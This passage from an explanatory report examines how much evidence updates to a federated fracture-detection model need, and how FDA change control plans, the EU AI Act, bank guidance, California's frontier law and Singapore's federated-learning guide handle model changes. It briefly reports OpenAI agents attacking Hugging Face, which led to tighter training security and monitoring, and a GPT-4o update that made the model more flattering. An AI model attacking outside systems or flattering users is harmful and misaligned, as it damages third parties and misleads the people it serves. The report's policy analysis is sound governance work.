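| Correct repair by an engineer after 2,000 cases | 295 | 455 | 293 |
| Automatic repair, simple check only | 139 | 940 | 1,126 |
| Automatic repair with the gate | 82 | 236 | 228 |

Waiting for the engineer led to more errors than the gated repairs did, so the objection has some merit. But for two of the three changes, repairing quickly with too little evidence was worse than not repairing at all. Akhtyamov assumed the delay of 2,000 cases, and a faster engineer would improve the results in the second row.

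OpenAI's experience is weaker support for the objection, because the delays mostly held back new models rather than leaving people with a broken one. In August 2026 the company tightened security for its training runs after its agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this caused significant costs and delays to its research, and many workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems. Monitoring alone added an estimated 20 percent to the computing it covered. OpenAI also says its new requirements slow down releases.

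The amount of evidence an operator should demand before a repair depends on how quickly it could notice and undo a bad one. Suppose that the hospitals see 120 fractures a month and their outdated model misses 16 percent of them. A repair should reduce this to 10 percent, but a faulty one might raise it to 25 percent. If the repair is good, delaying it for two months of testing would lead to about 14 more missed fractures. If it is faulty, releasing it at once would lead to about 32 more if nobody noticed for three months. Testing first is better only if the chance of a fault exceeds about 31 percent.

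| Length of testing | Time to notice and undo a fault | Testing first is better if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3 months | 31% |
| 2 weeks | 3 months | 10% |
| 2 months | 1 week | 84% |

The calculation assumes that the test is perfect and that a missed fracture counts the same wherever it happens. If the fault affected only hospital 3, nobody would notice it quickly, and that hospital's patients would suffer all the harm from the experiment. The case for testing first would then be much stronger than it appears from the average.

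The objection therefore supports fast tests, close monitoring and a reliable way to reverse changes, but it is a poor reason to skip the evidence. Restoring a version that the board has already approved needs little new evidence, unless conditions have changed so much that the approval no longer applies. A new emergency measure can start with weak evidence if it expires automatically. For example, a coordinator that suspects an attack could switch from the mean to the median for two weeks while someone inspects hospital 3's server and records. If nobody has confirmed the attack by then, the mean returns automatically, and the coordinator has to make the full case to keep the median.

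## When a change needs fresh approval

A federation's board can approve a temporary switch to the median for its own members. If the fracture model is also a regulated medical product, someone outside the federation may have to agree. Regulators can require fresh approval for each significant version, authorise a range of changes in advance, or allow changes and monitor the results.

### The case for each answer

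Fresh approval is the most cautious answer. An algorithm that keeps learning can diverge from the version the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out. The best argument for a new review is that someone with no stake in the product sees evidence about the finished model. Under the other two answers, the manufacturer, which usually wants to release the update, runs the tests and judges the results.

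The main drawback of requiring fresh approval is delay. If a review took three months, a federation that retrained monthly would have three newer versions waiting by the time it ended. Manufacturers might respond by not retraining, which would leave patients with an outdated model. Under FDA's rules, the manufacturer also makes the first judgement about which versions are significant. If it compares each version only with the last, it could judge each of twenty harmful updates insignificant.

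Authorisation in advance avoids most of the delay, because the regulator reviews the method once instead of every model it produces. Advance authorisation also fixes the tests before anyone knows which updates will pass them, so the manufacturer can't lower the standard to let a disappointing version pass. But a regulator can authorise in advance only changes that somebody has foreseen.

The case for monitoring is strongest when nobody has changed the product. When hospital 3 replaced its scanner, the fracture model could have become less accurate without any update, so a rule about new versions would not have applied. Paulsen (2024), in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, a presentation for FDA, quotes agency officials saying that AI should be monitored where people use it. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, a 2025 FDA draft discusses monitoring plans that would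 detect data drift.

But monitoring detects a harmful update only after it has reached patients, and small sites gather evidence slowly. Hospital 3 needed about three months to be reasonably sure that its miss rate had risen. Monitoring everything is also expensive. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think-tank paper (Coleman, 2025), therefore proposes concentrating monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to the ordinary safety rules for devices. This is a sensible way to save money, but a federation's model can look predictable on average while getting worse at one hospital.

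The three answers work better together than alone. A plan can cover expected updates, a fresh review can cover unexpected ones, and monitoring can cover changes that nobody made. The FDA's system already combines them to some extent.

### The FDA's change control plans

A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a manufacturer plans to make to a device and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device needs no further application if it is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. Congress authorized this arrangement in December 2022. FDA staff stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional.

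FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a 2024 edition of the same title. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) describes the same main provisions in both editions. The guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers are legally required to seek approval for a significant change that a plan does not cover.

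A plan has three parts. For the fracture model, they might look like this:

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The manufacturer might propose to retrain the model every month on new records from the same kinds of scanner, to raise the share of fractures it detects. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that somebody can test, with a reason for each.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It states in advance which results are good enough.
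3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they would do in combination.

Several provisions address repeated retraining. The manufacturer should compare each new version with the original device as well as with its latest predecessor, so that small losses in performance don't add up unnoticed. It should keep the test data away from the developers and, if it intends to reuse the data, explain how it will prevent bias. If an update fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record this and not release the update. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

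Most devices reach the American market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the law requires the new device to match the version that FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. An updated version can serve as the reference version only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

For example, the manufacturer of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, updated it under an authorised plan, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients, respectively, that it classifies correctly). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. For subgroups, the new version could perform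 worse than the prior version only within an allowed margin.

The prior version is the original only for the first update. Later updates should be compared with the original on subgroup as well as overall performance, because losses in a small subgroup could add up across updates while the overall figure still met its target.

### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA will consider plans that let software install updates without a person's approval. It regards these plans as more complex, advises manufacturers to discuss them early, and suggests limiting what an automatic update may do. For the fracture model, the software might release a new version only if that version detected at least 90 percent of fractures on a fixed test set and fell no more than 3 points below the original at any hospital. Updates can range from continuous to once a year or less often.

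A plan may also let the device develop differently at different sites. The manufacturer then has to say which local conditions justify a local change, and each site's instructions should describe the version it has. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a program recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition and sends the new version only to the sites concerned.

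This would suit a method like Ditto, which gives each hospital its own model, but it would require more testing because three hospitals with monthly updates would produce 36 versions a year. In the earlier calculation, the hospitals needed about 200 fractures to detect a fall of 8 points in the detection rate. Hospital 3 sees 12 a month, so it would need nearly 17 months to test one local version on its own patients with the same reliability. A plan for monthly local updates would have to use evidence from other hospitals, whose patients may not resemble hospital 3's.

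### Changes outside a plan

If the plan lists the change and the manufacturer followed the methods and met the standards in the protocol, the manufacturer records the change and needs no new submission. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer departed from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules for device changes apply.

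FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices:

| Device | Covered by its plan | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict a crisis before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the minimum specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
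| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining with a different standard for the correct answers |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more types of X-ray machine | Detection of collapsed lungs, even with equal accuracy |

The manufacturer retrained the monitor as planned and then noticed that, as a by-product, it could predict crises in advance. In this example, the manufacturer needs to make a new submission because it wants to advertise that ability. A change in learned behaviour that nobody advertises, or notices, might not lead to one.

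Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within the medical conditions and patients for which FDA authorised it. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission. If a manufacturer doesn't follow its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seek to have it seized or to stop its sale.

### A new loss weighting

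Suppose the manufacturer of the intensive-care monitor doubles the weight of false alarms in the loss. The plan in FDA's example allows the manufacturer to retrain the model "with more data" to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a margin of the original model's. FDA doesn't specify the numbers, so assume the original model detects 90 percent of crises and the margin is 2 percentage points.

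| What the plan says about the loss | Result of the new weighting | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay fixed | Fewer false alarms, sensitivity reliably above 88% | No, because the method differs from the protocol |
| The weight of false alarms may rise up to threefold | The same | Yes |
| The weight of false alarms may rise up to threefold | Fewer false alarms, sensitivity 85% | No, because the update fails its test |
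| Nothing | Fewer false alarms, sensitivity reliably above 88% | Probably not |

The last answer is a judgement, but two good reasons support it. First, in its questions about retraining, FDA names loss functions among the parts of a device that a manufacturer might plan to modify, and asks for the details and a specific reason for each change. A manufacturer could therefore have asked for permission to change the loss function. Second, the update in the ventilator example fell outside the plan because it used a different standard for the correct answers, even though the plan listed the retraining. A manufacturer in doubt can ask FDA before it releases the update.

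The performance test remains necessary even when the plan permits the new loss weights. If the model's risk estimates were accurate and the alarm sounded above 50 percent, doubling the weight of false alarms in the loss would have the same effect as raising the threshold to 67 percent. A review of the training code would reveal only the change to the loss, while a test of sensitivity and false alarms would measure the effect of either change.

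### How many devices have plans

Most authorised AI devices have no predetermined change control plan, but estimates of the share that do vary. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 percent.

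These counts are hard to reconcile with a third. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, of which FDA cleared 22 in 2025. Those 22 and the 28 devices from 2024 make 50 in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three. The radiology study also leaves only 12 devices for all other years, but the study of 2024 counted 15 radiology devices in that year.

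Inconsistencies in the official records probably explain part of the disagreement. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, FDA's public database didn't match the device's summary, so the count depends on which record a researcher uses. The studies may also have defined AI devices or plans differently. The evidence suggests that plans are still uncommon, though they are spreading in radiology.

Dabek and colleagues also checked what was publicly reported about each plan:

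| Element | Share of plans for which it was reported |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

The public summaries cover all four elements for 72 percent of the plans. The gaps are more likely to be in the summaries than in the plans, because FDA expects every plan to contain a protocol and an impact assessment. Of the plans for notifying users, 70 percent relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33 percent on notices in the program and 30 percent on direct messages. More than half used at least two methods. A doctor who relies on experience with the old version is unlikely to reread the instructions after each update, so a notice in the program seems better.

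In the radiology study, most planned changes concerned retraining, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. The public summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and no drift threshold that would trigger retraining. Hospitals that buy these devices therefore can't tell from the summaries what would prompt an update or how soon anyone would notice a bad one.

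Dabek and colleagues see the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. One barrier may be legal risk, since a manufacturer that departs from its plan can be worse off than one that never had a plan. Many manufacturers may also have no significant changes in mind.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act also requires fresh approval for some changes but not for those fixed in advance. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

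Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act will require a new assessment after every substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be, and regards the FDA's predetermined change control plans as the most developed model to follow. It also notes that the European rules for medical devices have no direct equivalent of a substantial modification, so a manufacturer must apply two different tests.

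The missing standard of detail matters a great deal because, if a short description were enough, "We will retrain each month on our members' data" would cover almost any change of membership. A narrower description, such as "We will retrain on data from these three hospitals, each with an effective weight within five points of its declared one", would cover very few changes and be much better evidence that somebody assessed the change in advance.

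Article 15(4) covers feedback loops. If a system continues to learn, its provider must design it to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. The bank whose forecasts raised its borrowers' default rate is a fairly clear case. A hospital that leaves a federation because the model serves its patients badly is arguably another, since the model's errors then determine whose data train the next version. But the duty concerns the system's design, so a loop that changes the effective objective every month doesn't by itself trigger a new assessment.

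### Banks and frontier models

An older approach from American bank supervision put the duty on the user of a model. In guidance from 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to validate material changes to their models and to compare the predictions of vendor models with their own outcomes. A bank that used a shared fraud detector could thus discover that the detector had become worse for its own customers, even if its average performance across all banks had improved.

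California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires disclosure but not approval for the most powerful models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

The effect of such a rule depends largely on what counts as a substantial change. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which came before the law, might have seemed a minor technical change, but it made the model much more flattering. A developer that released a new checkpoint every few hours could treat each one as an insubstantial change unless it had set a threshold for material change relative to a reference version.

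### Singapore's guide to federated learning

Singapore's government technology agency has written a guide specifically for federated learning. It is advice for organisations that run a federation, not a law. GovTech Singapore asks for the same discipline about evidence when a federation retrains its model as when it first trains it, and connects particular events to particular responses:

| Event | Response |
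|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Run the approved procedure and compare the result with the prior model |
| Worse performance | Examine each participant's results, data drift and recent changes of data format |
| Data drift | Review the distributions of inputs and correct answers, and any missing data |
| Change of participants | Repeat the admission procedure, renew security certificates and, where needed, amend the members' agreement |
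| New model version | Complete a model card, privacy tests, a security review and a release check |

GovTech Singapore's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* lists admitting a participant and releasing a model among the decisions that need formal sign-off. The members' agreement should define how participants join, leave or are suspended, and how the federation handles poor or outdated updates. Before releasing a model, the federation should compile a file of evidence that includes the approved participants, training settings and test results.

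Such a file could include most of the claims that a federation would need to support before a change. The response to a change of participants is weaker. Certificates and contracts establish who may connect to the coordinator, but they don't show which hospitals' patients are worse off when a hospital leaves. The guide's comparison with the prior model also allows small losses to accumulate. However, the agency recommends keeping approved versions for a possible rollback, and one of these could serve as the reference version.

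### The same code with different members

Suppose a company runs the three-hospital federation and sells the fracture model. Hospital 3 leaves the federation but keeps using the product. Nobody edits the code, but the next monthly retraining replaces model B with model A. As in the earlier example, the loss triples for hospital 3's patients and falls by 15 percent at the two remaining hospitals. If the company tested the model only on current members, it would report an improvement. The outcome under any rule that relies on the company's performance tests therefore depends on whether hospital 3's patients are still in the test set.

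| Rule | Would anyone notice the departure? | Who would have to act or report? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, without a plan | FDA would normally see the retrained version. It would learn of the departure from the description of the data, if at all. | The company, to FDA before release |
| FDA, with a plan | Yes, if the plan fixes the mix of hospitals or tests hospital 3's patients separately | The company, in its own records if the plan covers the update, otherwise to FDA |
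| EU AI Act | Yes, if the departure falls outside the planned changes and affects compliance | The company, through a new conformity assessment |
| US bank guidance of 2011, for a similar model at banks | The departed bank could notice its own losses if it kept using the model | Each bank that uses the model, to its own management |
| California's law | No, since a fracture model is far too small | Nobody |
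| Singapore's guide | Yes, because a change of participants is itself an event that calls for a response | The federation's operator, to whoever signs off its decisions |

FDA asks manufacturers how many sites supply data, where those sites are, and whether the data represent the people for whom the device is intended. These questions would help if the company answered them precisely. If it had promised data from all three hospitals, it could no longer follow its plan after hospital 3 left, and FDA would regard that as a deviation. If it had promised data from "participating hospitals", it could carry on. If the update then passed its tests, FDA might hear of it only in a summary attached to the next submission, perhaps years later.

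The European rule could cover more changes, because the Act sets requirements for training data as well as accuracy. Article 10 requires the data to sufficiently represent the people the provider intends the system to be used on. If the system is still intended for hospital 3's patients but is no longer trained on their data, the change may affect compliance even if average accuracy improves. The company could still avoid a new assessment if its documentation had provided for changes in membership, which is another reason to demand detailed documentation.

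An advantage of 2011-style bank supervision is that users measure their own results. Hospital 3 knows that it has left and can count its missed fractures, so a similar duty on hospitals would reveal the harm even if the company's tests did not. The company would still have to act on the result.

None of these rules deals well with a hospital that is still listed as a participant but no longer contributes to the model. If the coordinator's filter rejects every update from hospital 3, the list of participants stays the same, so even Singapore's trigger does not apply. GovTech Singapore does recommend displaying each participant's results and the share of clients that drop out, which might reveal the problem if the operator counts rejected updates as missing.

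A change control plan could close this gap by using effective weights instead of a list of members. The company could promise to stop automatic releases whenever a hospital's effective weight moved more than five percentage points from its declared weight, or whenever the model became significantly worse than the original at any hospital that used it, including hospitals that had left the federation. Hospital 3's weight would fall from 10 percent to zero, so the release would stop before anyone had missed a fracture. The company would then have to tell the regulator why it wanted to continue without hospital 3's data. Hospital 3 would also need to have agreed in its contract to keep supplying test results after it left.
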